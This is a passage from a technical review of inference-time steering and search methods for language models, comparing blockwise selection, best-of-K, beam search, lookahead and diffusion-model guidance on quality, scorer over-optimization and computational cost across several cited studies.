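Mudgal and colleagues tested this form of control on Google's PaLM 2 models. They compared how much each method gained at a given KL divergence from the base model. For blockwise selection and best-of-K, they used upper bounds on the divergence, which may make these methods look further from the base model than they were.

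The first experiment rewarded long answers. Mudgal and colleagues chose length because it can be measured exactly, so the reward can't rise unless the answers actually get longer. Blockwise selection with K = 6 produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-K with K = 50. Six candidates can be enough because blockwise selection makes a new choice for each block. Under the bound, one choice among six adds at most 0.96 to the divergence and one choice among 50 adds at most 2.93, so three choices among six have about the same limit as one among 50.

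That result used CD-Q, the scorer that learns from its own next predictions. Blockwise selection with CD-FUDGE did much worse on length, although both scorers had worked well for steering single tokens. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that CD-FUDGE's noisier predictions are the cause. Always taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select candidates whose scores are too high, while token-by-token sampling doesn't always choose the top-scoring token.

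The second experiment aimed for helpful and harmless answers. A much larger model, PaLM 2-L, picked the better of two answers, so a high reward alone did not count as success. Blockwise selection beat PPO and IPO, a relative of DPO, by a wide margin with either scorer. Best-of-K did better still. It applies the more accurate reward model to complete answers, so it has no forecasting error.

The ranking was the same for summaries of Reddit posts, again with PaLM 2-L as the judge. Best-of-K did best, followed by blockwise selection with CD-Q and then IPO. Blockwise selection thus used fewer candidates with no loss of quality when the goal was length, but with some loss on the two goals that depended on human preferences.

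Steering towards helpful and harmless answers had the side effect of making them longer. When Mudgal and colleagues added a second scorer that penalized length, the answers returned to their original length, but the judge preferred a smaller share of them. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from length itself, though the experiment doesn't show whether longer answers were more helpful or the judge just liked them.

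Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between the judge's preference and KL divergence, likely because a scorer has less information when comparing a few words than a sentence or two. Shorter blocks also require more choices, each of which adds to the divergence, so keeping the total fixed means using fewer candidates per choice. Mudgal and colleagues tried blocks of up to 32 tokens. With longer blocks, the savings over best-of-K would disappear.

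The scorers transferred well to other base models. Mudgal and colleagues moved the length scorer to PaLM 2-S and the helpfulness scorer to PaLM 2-XS without retraining, and both performed about as well as best-of-K. The helpfulness scorer did better relative to best-of-K than it had on the original model. These models all belong to one family, so the result doesn't contradict Deng and Raffel's difficulty with LLaMA.

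Mudgal and colleagues also combined training with steering by applying CD-Q to a model already trained with DPO, again without changing the scorer. With K = 8, the combination reached a total divergence of about 5, half from training and half from selection. Steering alone needed K = 32 for a similar result. The combination was narrowly the best method at larger divergences.

Other experiments compared methods that generate the same number of tokens. When the goal was longer answers, blockwise selection on the original model beat best-of-K on the DPO model at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. When the goal was helpfulness, the two selection methods performed about equally on the DPO model at K = 4.

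### When the score rises and the text gets worse

A small example shows why more candidates can make over-optimization worse. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a phrase that earns the top score of 1, although the draft's true quality is 0. The scorer is exactly right about all other drafts, whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-K then gives these averages:

| K | Measured score | True quality | Limit on KL divergence |
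|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 2.93 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 4.30 |

As the number of candidates grows, the score keeps rising, but quality peaks at about ten. With 200 candidates, the sample contains at least one flawed draft 87% of the time, and the program always picks one. A scorer that judges 99% of drafts correctly is therefore good enough for best-of-10 but not for best-of-200.

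A low KL divergence doesn't rule this out. In this example, quality has collapsed by the time the divergence reaches 4.3, well below Mudgal and colleagues' cut-off of 10. Best-of-K wouldn't reach that cut-off until K was about 60,000. A separate judge, such as PaLM 2-L in their experiments, is a better safeguard if it doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

In the toxicity experiment, however, toxicity kept falling up to the highest strength, as measured by Perspective, which was separate from RAD's scorer. Perplexity and diversity, which the scorer did not measure, got worse. In the maths tests of Q♯, by contrast, too much strength under ordinary controlled decoding lowered accuracy, which the steering was meant to improve.

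Broken text can also score well on automatic checks. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) had a model write without commas. When it filled in 16 tokens at once instead of one, its success rate rose from 80% to 99%, but its perplexity got worse. Degraded text can easily avoid commas, so the higher success rate did not mean better writing.

### Weak and strong guidance in diffusion language models

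That experiment used a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The usual way to strengthen control in such a model is classifier-free guidance. At each step the program calculates the logits with the prompt and without it, then uses

logits with the prompt + w × (logits with the prompt − logits without it)

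where w is the strength. This promotes tokens that the prompt makes more likely. Classifier-free guidance doesn't use a prefix scorer and makes no forecast of the finished text, so the results say nothing about scorers. They do show how a current model responds to a wide range of strengths.

Zhou and colleagues tested LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 13 tasks with 200 prompts each. They measured success on all 13 tasks and perplexity on seven. The table shows four of those seven tasks, with the success rate followed by the perplexity.

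| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use 3 given words | 69%, 43 | 86%, 32 | 84%, 45 | 77%, 124 |
| Use 10 given words | 38%, 40 | 64%, 32 | 73%, 51 | 63%, 128 |
| Keep to a given length | 33%, 255 | 88%, 121 | 81%, 257 | 57%, 1,364 |
| Express a given sentiment | 59%, 84 | 67%, 31 | 64%, 53 | 58%, 132 |

Weak guidance improved both success and perplexity on all seven tasks compared with the unguided model. Perplexity was always lowest at w = 0.5, and at w = 4 it was between 3.6 and 11 times as high. Success usually peaked at a low w too. On these tasks, very strong guidance made the text less fluent and also met the target less often than a weaker setting did.

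Prompts differ widely in how they respond to guidance, which the averages don't show. Across the 13 tasks, 62% of prompts needed guidance to do well and 23% succeeded without it. Another 9% did worse with strong guidance, and weaker guidance brought no gain that made up for the loss. Most of the rest failed at every strength. A second diffusion model, Dream-7B, gave nearly the same proportions. A single strength for a whole task will therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

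The timing of guidance also mattered. Zhou and colleagues applied guidance at w = 2 and looked for the earliest point at which they could switch it off for each prompt. That point often came while more than half of the text was still blank. Switching guidance off then kept average success within their margin of 3 percentage points on all 13 tasks, and raised success on sentiment from 67% to 71%.

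These averages include prompts for which guidance never switched off. Among the prompts where it did, five of the 12 tasks missed the 3-point margin, though all stayed within 5 points. Perplexity fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, from 228 to 122 on the length task and from 89 to 23 on the task that required using a letter a given number of times. Late guidance therefore reduced fluency while adding little control.

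Starting with strong guidance and reducing it isn't always best. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) compared constant guidance on LLaDA with schedules that rose or fell during generation. When turning negative sentences into positive ones, the model succeeded 33% of the time with constant guidance, 38% with a rising schedule and 26% with a falling one. Perplexity was 137, 326 and 95, respectively.

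This trade-off was less consistent across tasks than the paper describes. When the model had to include ten given words or shorten a sentence, the falling schedules had lower success and higher perplexity than constant guidance. A schedule that a small network learned for each task beat constant guidance on both measures in every task. However, its training reward included the same perplexity measure as the test, so readers may not notice some of the gain in fluency.

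Giving the model more steps removed much of the repetition that seemed to come from the guidance, which was the worst damage in the sample texts. With constant guidance and 30 steps, LLaDA wrote of a ship "carrying tons tons long tons of valuable cargo", because the prompt required the words "tons" and "long". With 60 steps and the same required words, it wrote a normal sentence in which the ship was "carrying tons of water". Average perplexity on this task fell from 108 to 61, while the share of sentences with all ten required words fell only from 74% to 71%.

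## Experiments on beam width, number of candidates and lookahead

Steering strength sets how much a scorer's forecasts count. Whoever runs the search must also choose how many partial texts to compare and how far to look ahead before comparing them. Comparing more texts raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of picking one that the scorer overrates.

### Four settings that share a name

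A search over partial texts has four main settings: the number of texts it keeps after each step, the number of continuations it samples from each, the length of a step, and the lookahead depth (how far it simulates each continuation before scoring it). "Beam width" normally means the number of texts kept, but *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the number of continuations sampled from each text. With a budget of 256 candidates and a "beam width" of 4, its search keeps 64 partial texts and samples four continuations from each. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate symbols for the texts kept, the samples drawn from each and the total number of samples.

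Suppose a program samples 16 candidates at each step. If it keeps one text and samples 16 continuations, this is blockwise selection, and all the candidates share the same opening. If it keeps four texts and samples four continuations of each, it can pursue up to four approaches at once. If it keeps 16 texts and samples one continuation of each, it discards nothing until the texts are complete, so this is best-of-16. The three searches generate about the same amount of text but differ greatly in how much they rely on scores of unfinished text.

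### Why the highest score tends to be too high

The more candidates a search compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) calculate how many candidates a search can compare before this bias outweighs real differences in quality.

Their model has n candidates, of which one is correct. The correct candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. Each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The correct candidate's score is right on average because it is a single draw. The other n − 1 candidates get as many chances at a lucky error, so the best of their scores exceeds their true quality by about σ × √(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this bonus equal to Δ and solving for n gives

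largest useful pool = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

The scorer's signal-to-noise ratio is Δ/σ. In the last column, the search keeps k texts and samples k continuations of each, so it compares k² candidates.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Largest useful pool | Largest useful k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as a worst case. Several candidates may be correct, and even if only one is, a search that keeps k texts loses it only if at least k wrong ones outscore it. The square-root formula also overestimates the largest error in small pools. The largest of seven errors averages 1.35σ, but the formula gives 1.97σ.

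A search past the limit isn't necessarily worse than no search. With eight candidates and a ratio of 2, which is close to the limit, the correct candidate gets the highest score 71% of the time, while a random pick would find it 12.5% of the time. With ten candidates and a ratio of 1, which is nearly four times the limit, the correct candidate gets the highest score 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick.

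If the share of correct candidates stays the same as the pool grows, errors of this kind never make a single selection worse, because a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. Wider search does real harm only when the scorer is systematically wrong, as in the over-optimization example, where a certain phrase always earned the top score.

### A test of widths from one to four

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions from ten subjects that include maths, medicine and logic. Three language models wrote the reasoning steps, which were ranked by either Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, or the perplexity of the reasoning under the model that wrote it (lower is better). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Width 1 involves no selection, and width 4 means keeping four of 16 candidate texts at every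 step.

| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
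| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

With the process reward model, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points, and the weakest language model gained the most. Keeping two texts instead of one produced more than 60% of each language model's gain. With perplexity, no beam width improved accuracy noticeably, and Llama lost 5.4 points at width 4. That loss is less certain than the gains because Llama's standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points.

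The results fit the theory that a noisier scorer supports a narrower search, but they don't test the formula's numbers. Dalal and colleagues did not report a measured signal-to-noise ratio for either scorer. At width 4, the largest they tried, one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single A100 graphics processor. The width at which the process reward model would stop helping, if there is one, is unknown.

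On 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly without selection and wrongly at width 4, the wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the correct ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for low perplexity should find low-perplexity texts whether or not they are correct. In one search, a correct path and the incorrect path chosen over it differed in score by only 0.009.

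### Guided search against repeated sampling

Even if a search beats a single sample, it can be a poor use of computation if sampling many complete solutions works better. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared search with sampling many complete solutions on GSM8K and MATH. Their search samples eight next steps for each partial solution it keeps. They measured coverage, which is how many problems had at least one correct solution among those completed.

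The table shows how much higher coverage on MATH was with search than with repeated sampling, in percentage points, when DeepSeekMath 7B generated the solutions. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Scorer and number of completed solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
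| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search beat repeated sampling at every difficulty level when each method completed one solution, but lost at every level when each completed 32. Across MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at as few as four solutions. Search fell further behind on difficulty levels that Yu and colleagues had left out of training. At level 5, the deficit for search with the value model grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

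The comparison matches the methods by number of completed solutions. This favours search, which generates roughly eight candidate steps for every one it keeps, though another choice in the comparison works against it. Search did worse at 32 solutions even though it generated about eight times as much text. Its lead over a single attempt when each method produces one solution would probably shrink or vanish against eight attempts.

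Measuring coverage favours repeated sampling because it counts a correct solution even if nobody can tell which of the 32 it is. Coverage is the right measure for code with reliable tests or proofs that a program can check. Someone who needs one answer to an ordinary maths question has to choose among the solutions, and may lose much of the advantage of repeated sampling when choosing.

Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the selection of candidates. When the search kept eight of 64 candidates at each step, between 77% and 89% of the unsolved problems failed because the value model discarded all the valid partial solutions available at some step. The rest failed because the language model wrote no valid candidate at some step.

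These shares depend on a generous definition of "valid". On MATH, a partial solution counted as valid if at least one of 16 sampled completions reached the right answer, so 64 candidates had 1,024 completions in total. Even if the language model solved a problem only once in 300 attempts, at least one candidate for the first step would probably have qualified. Some of the failures therefore came from discarding candidates that had little chance of leading to the right answer.

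The value model's mistakes still seem to matter, because selection improved when Yu and colleagues replaced the top eight candidates with a random draw that only slightly favoured higher scores. The share of selections that kept a valid partial solution rose by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and by 11.2 points on both held-out difficulty levels. One possible reason is that the highest-scoring candidates resemble one another and fail together, while a random draw selects a more varied set. Increasing the number of candidates while still keeping eight didn't help, and sometimes lowered coverage.

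### Looking ahead before choosing

Lookahead is meant to make scoring easier. After the language model writes a step, the program simulates what comes next and scores the longer text. This can't improve an exact forecast of the expected reward, which already averages over what comes next. It helps only if the scorer is more accurate on longer texts.

Snell and colleagues ran the main early test on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. Their "process reward model" was really a value model trained on sampled completions. For each candidate step, the program simulated one or three further steps, always choosing the most likely tokens. This avoids random variation but shows only one possible continuation. If a step leads to a dead end 60% of the time and to a solution 40% of the time, the simulation may show only the dead end.

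Snell and colleagues counted N candidates with a lookahead of k steps as N × (k + 1) generations, so that they could compare the methods at equal compute. With a budget of 256 generations, a lookahead of three steps allows only 64 candidates.

Beam search without lookahead clearly beat best-of-K at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead generally did worse than both at the same budget. Snell and colleagues give two explanations: the simulations use up compute, and a stronger search finds more flaws in the scorer. They found some solutions padded with repetitive steps and others cut down to one or two steps. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, so it doesn't show whether looking ahead made each choice worse.

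The best method also depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the base model solved each problem in 2,048 attempts. They divided the problems into five groups of equal size:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew.
- On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-K.
- On the hardest, no method made much progress.

On easy problems, the base model already writes many good solutions, so search can improve little and can still select texts that the scorer overrates. On harder problems, good steps are less common, and choosing them early can lead to solutions that the base model would rarely write without search.

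This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' results, in which search lost most heavily on harder problems. But Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of one final answer and used the same scorer to choose it after both search and repeated sampling, so repeated sampling got no credit for a correct solution that the scorer failed to pick.

Yu and colleagues also tried the longest possible lookahead. They completed each partial solution once and scored the result with the same value model. On MATH, the share of selections that kept a valid partial solution rose by 1.7 percentage points, much less than it did with the nearly random draw. Averaging the scores from before and after completion lowered the share by 0.8 points.

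### Search in open-ended text

Controlling a property such as sentiment differs from solving a maths problem because many continuations can succeed and a scorer can often recognize one after a few words. In this setting, Liu and colleagues used tree search, guided by the critic from PPO, to look for positive continuations of negative openings and negative continuations of positive ones. Tree search had a higher success rate than sampling from the same PPO model, by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative text. Fluency, measured by perplexity, and diversity stayed about the same.

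Best-of-50 brought little or no improvement on this task. This may be because the critic, which chose the best of the 50 finished texts, ranked them poorly, rather than because too few of them were good. Tree search depends less on any single estimate from the critic, so the comparison reflects the critic's accuracy as well as the difference between searching and sampling.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. Toxicity fell by 34% relative to PPO alone, and commonsense statements written to help a second model answer questions became 12% more useful. The win rate in human evaluation rose by 5 percentage points for helpful and harmless chatbot answers.

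Tu and colleagues compared their forecast-guided beam search with greedy decoding and ordinary beam search. The task was to write a sentence containing several given words. The table shows the average percentage of those words that appeared.

| Model | Greedy | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 87.5 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
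| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 88.7 | 89.4 | 97.6 |

Keeping more texts with ordinary beam search hardly changed how many of the required words the models included. Adding the forecast made them include more, and it also brought the sentences closer to human-written references. For Falcon-40B, the BLEU score was 14.5 with greedy decoding, 17.2 with ordinary beam search and 17.7 with the forecast. Some of the gain in word coverage may have come from the guided search also adding the required words to its candidates at every step.

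These studies compare decoding methods more than they compare search widths or depths. They support searching with a suitable scorer, but they don't establish how large the search should be.

### Long reasoning needs few choices

Recent reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a search that scores every sentence would make hundreds of choices. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that making far fewer choices worked better. They used a small DeepSeek reasoning model and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces. On 30 problems from the AIME 2024 competition, they tried steps from 16 to 16,384 tokens long. Steps of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three budgets tested.

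The guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, so the best search made only about three choices in a typical response. Very short blocks also did worse in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, and frequent choices give an imperfect scorer more chances to discard a good approach.

Wang and colleagues also found that sampling two continuations from each kept text worked best at all five budgets they tried. They call this a beam width of 2, but it means keeping many partial texts, 32 at a budget of 64. Keeping only one text and sampling all 64 continuations from it gives the least variety, because every candidate then contains that text's mistakes. At larger budgets, it helped to increase variety further by splitting the search into several independent ones.

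At the end, the program grouped the completed solutions by answer, added up the value model's scores in each group and chose the answer with the highest total. With this weighted vote, search did better than independent sampling. When the program returned the single highest-scoring solution, search did not improve on independent sampling. A vote can correct for one overrated solution if enough others reach a different answer, but picking the top score returns the overrated solution.

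Wider search often failed to improve the accuracy of other reasoning models. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam size exceeded two, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed level or declined. Models that don't produce long reasoning also lost accuracy, though more gradually.

### The same scores in different searches

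*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* compares search methods under more controlled conditions, with Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B answering questions on maths, science, common sense and logic. One scorer judged whether each step was correct, and another predicted whether the solution would reach the right answer. Beam search kept five partial solutions and sampled five next steps for each.

The paper's own method, VGSC, builds five solutions independently. For each step, it proposes a continuation and accepts it with a probability equal to its score raised to a power α. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring higher scores. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the five finished solutions. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of questions.

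| Method | Step scores only | Future scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, top solution | 46.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Beam search, then vote | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| VGSC, α = 5 | 61.0% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Beam search with step scores did worse than a single unguided sample, which scored 47.9%. It raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6% to 77.4%, but the step scorer had been trained on MATH problems. On science questions, it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8%, while the same beam search with future scores reached 64.8%. Future scores, which predict success, were clearly the better signal for a search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidates. Mixing in step scores lowered the average from 58.7% to 53.6%.

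How a search used the scores mattered just as much. Step scores gave 46.0% when beam search returned its top solution, 57.0% with a vote and 61.0% with VGSC at α = 5. Beam search's solutions were also much more alike, and five nearly identical solutions add little to a vote. On a diversity measure that compares the wording of completed solutions, beam search scored 0.147 on MATH, against 0.277 for VGSC at α = 10 and 0.487 for unguided sampling.

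The setup here favors VGSC, but its lead over simpler methods is modest. Beam search with future scores and a vote reached 60.7%, while 25 independent solutions, generated without any search and with votes weighted by their step scores, reached 59.4%.

Larger searches made the weakness of step scores more visible. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (VGSC) tested 100 questions from each of three sets, raising the number of solutions and the number of candidates per step together from one to eight. Beam search remained competitive on MATH. With step scores, its accuracy started to fall at about three solutions and three candidates per step on science questions, and at about five of each on OlympiadBench, a harder set of maths problems. When the product of the two numbers was fixed at 36, VGSC usually did best with six to nine solutions, which meant six to four candidates per step.

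The kind of scorer may explain the apparent conflict between these findings and the gains that Dalal and colleagues got from a process reward model on ten subjects. Math-Shepherd was trained on how often sampled completions of a step reached the right answer, while the step scorer used with VGSC was trained on judgements of the steps themselves.

### Buying a wider search or a better scorer

Wang and colleagues applied four scorers to 256 solutions from the small DeepSeek model and averaged accuracy over four sets of 30 competition problems. Their abstract gives 64 as the number of solutions used for the best result, but their results table gives 256. A single attempt was right 19.4% of the time, and an unweighted majority vote reached 39.7%.

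| Scorer | Weighted vote without search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| New value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference-style reward model, 1.5 billion, same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 process reward model, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from sampling and voting, which require no scorer. The choice of scorer accounted for more of the remaining improvement than search did. Replacing the better of the two existing process reward models with the new value model raised search accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, while adding search to weighted voting with the new model raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. With either existing model, search added only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suspect that long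 reasoning traces were too unlike the text those models were trained on.

A scorer that works well with one base model can also work poorly with another. The new value model was trained on completions by the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When it guided the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 5.9 points higher than with a majority vote, but with the 14-billion-parameter version the lead was only 1.4 points. On one of the four competitions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% with guidance and 67.0% with a majority vote. Someone using that model would have reason to retrain the value model before generating more candidates.

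A wider search is the better use of compute when the scorer can identify good continuations that the base model seldom writes. The medium-difficulty problems of Snell and colleagues fit this description, as does Mistral's gain with a process reward model. If the base model already writes good texts often, a vote over independent samples may be enough. If the scorer can't distinguish good partial texts from bad ones, adding candidates mostly creates more chances for scoring errors. In constructed cases, beam search can go wrong even with a perfect scorer, so some of the compute should go to keeping the candidates diverse.

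Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing width 2 with width 1 on a few validation problems to see whether a wider search helps, and improving the scorer if it doesn't. They also suggest checking the gap between the top two scores. With perplexity as the scorer on biology questions, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. This is a weaker test than accuracy because a small gap is harmless if both candidates are good.

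Wang and colleagues tested how much the scorer contributes during the search. They kept the number of texts, the step length and the final weighted vote the same, but chose the intermediate continuations at random. This lowered accuracy at every budget. If random choices do just as well in another system, using the scorer to steer the search adds nothing there, though it may still be useful for the final vote.

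## What steering costs in computation and tuning

Steering takes extra computation because it requires estimating how the text will turn out. Depending on the method, a single answer can take twice the usual amount or more than a thousand times as much.

### The work behind a 500-token answer

A language model makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, so an unsteered answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

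| Method | Tokens generated | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 500 | 0 |
| Score 200 candidate tokens at each step | 500 | 100,000 |
| Score the whole vocabulary at once | 500 | 500 passes |
| Complete the text after each of 10 candidates | about 1.25 million | 5,000 |
| Blockwise selection, K = 8 and M = 25 | 4,000 | 160 |
| Best-of-8 | 4,000 | 8 |

The figure of 1.25 million comes from completing the text ten times at each of 500 steps. The earliest completions run to 499 tokens and the last are nearly empty, so they average about 250.

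The computation needed for each score depends on whether the scorer can reuse its work on the prefix. If it rereads the whole prefix for every candidate, computing the 100,000 scores in the second row requires reading about 25 million tokens, not counting the prompt. A scorer that reads strictly from left to right can save its internal results for the prefix and process only the new token, which cuts the total to 100,000 tokens. Deng and Raffel designed RAD's scorer this way.

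GenARM's scorer rates every token in the vocabulary in one pass. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a version of CD-Q that does the same, to speed up both training and decoding, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. If the scorer is as large as the base model, generating each token takes two passes of that size instead of one. A smaller scorer needs less computation.

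### Waiting time, memory and training

Two methods that use the same total computation can differ in how long a reader waits. Suppose the base model generates 50 tokens a second and the hardware can generate several texts in parallel at that speed. For a 500-token answer, best-of-8 shows nothing for ten seconds, then the whole answer. Blockwise selection shows its first 25 tokens after half a second, plus the time for scoring. Token-by-token steering shows its first token almost at once but generates every later token more slowly.

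Completing the text after each candidate is slow even on parallel hardware, because each step has to wait for the one before. The first token would take ten seconds and the whole answer about 42 minutes. Backtracking methods such as VGB are also slow, because the number of steps grows with the square of the text's length. A reader who sees the text before it is finished may also see words that the program later deletes.

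Steering also requires keeping both the base model and the scorer in memory at once. Best-of-K can generate all its texts before loading the scorer, but it needs memory for every text it generates in parallel.

The scorer has to be trained only once. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* trained its scorers on about 117,000 existing answers, which avoided sampling new ones from the base model. Training each scorer typically took a few hours on a single H200, a data-centre graphics processor. Methods that work with an ordinary reward model can skip this stage if a suitable one already exists.

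### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Often only one continuation makes sense, and scoring alternatives there wastes computation. *Sparse Junction Steering* proposes a method, SIA, that steers only when the base model's next-token distribution has high entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens z of p(z) × log p(z))

The entropy is 1.03 after "The soup was", where the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.72 after "Do you", where they are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The best threshold in SIA's tests was usually around 1.0, so the program would steer the word after "The soup was" but not the word after "Do you". However, in the translation example, the choice between "want" and "prefer" after "Do you" strongly affects formality. The paper acknowledges that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later on.

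Using entropy to choose which tokens to steer still worked better than the alternatives tested, including choosing tokens at random. Steering only the start of the answer worked fairly well for safety when the program steered few tokens, but it did poorly on helpfulness.

With 10 candidates per step and a scorer as large as the base model, steering every token takes about ten scorer passes per token. Steering 20% of tokens takes about two on average, and this was enough to match best-of-8 in most tests. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* counts this as a fourfold saving, comparing these two passes with the eight that best-of-8 needs. Including the base model's own pass makes the ratio three to eight. Including the scorer's reading of the eight finished answers would widen the gap again.

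The paper also measured running times on an H200, using 100 prompts one at a time. It compared plain best-of-K with best-of-K applied to SIA's answers, at settings that gave both the same quality.

| Base model | Best-of-K | Best-of-K with SIA | Memory, without and with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 s | 10.7 s | 4.2 GB, 8.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 s | 9.1 s | 8.6 GB, 19.7 GB |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5 s | 2.7 s | 7.0 GB, 14.6 GB |

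These speedups of 5.5 to 18.9 times are larger than the three- to sixfold reduction in forward passes that the paper reports, so fewer passes may not fully explain them. If best-of-K generated its candidates one after another, generating them in parallel would reduce the difference in waiting time.

Steering fewer tokens reduced quality only slightly and sometimes improved it. On general instructions, Qwen3-4B's average reward was 9.7 with every token steered and 11.1 with SIA, which steers only some tokens. GPT-4o, as a separate judge, also gave SIA a higher score (7.7 against 7.2 out of 10). On harmful requests, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with SIA than with every token steered.

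### Changing a few words with gradients

GGRO, the method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also intervenes when entropy is high, but it uses a reward model to propose a token rather than to score the base model's candidates. The base model writes until its entropy is high, which marks the end of a segment. GGRO then calculates how changes to the segment's tokens would affect the reward, picks a promising first token and has the base model rewrite the segment from there. It repeats this up to eight times and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

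The table gives the total time to generate 100 answers with Llama-3.1-8B. The short answers, limited to 150 tokens, are replies to chatbot prompts. The long ones, limited to 1,024 tokens, are solutions to MMLU-Pro questions, which test knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 212 min | 1,455 min |
| Best-of-64 | 201 min | 1,293 min |
| Beam search with 30-token chunks | 327 min | 1,860 min |
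| Rejection sampling | 100 min | 567 min |
| CARDS (rejection sampling by segment) | 92 min | 528 min |
| GGRO | 252 min | 367 min |

GGRO was 3.5 times as fast as best-of-64 on long answers but slower on short ones, partly because it used a higher entropy threshold for the reasoning questions and so intervened less often. Even the fastest method took nearly a minute for a short answer, and GGRO took two and a half minutes. The timing results omit the hardware and the unsteered model, so they don't show how much time GGRO adds to ordinary generation.

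The memory tests used one A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB. On harmful requests, GGRO needed 32 GB at its peak and best-of-64 needed 44 GB when it wrote 16 answers at a time. Rejection sampling needed 29 GB, so most of best-of-64's extra memory came from writing answers in parallel.

### Reusing guidance in diffusion models

Guiding a diffusion language model with a reward model can be especially slow. After filling in each token, the program makes a rough guess at the rest of the text, scores it and calculates how to change the probabilities for the remaining blanks. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) reduced this work by calculating the guidance once per group of eight tokens.

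The base model's probabilities are less safe to reuse, because filling in one token may change the best choice for another. In one example, parallel decoding with guidance failed to expand "CPA" correctly into "Certified Public Accountant". FastGuide therefore updates the base model's probabilities after every token, but only at positions near the last token and the next one. If the top choice for a position then has a probability below 0.5, FastGuide leaves that position blank for a later step.

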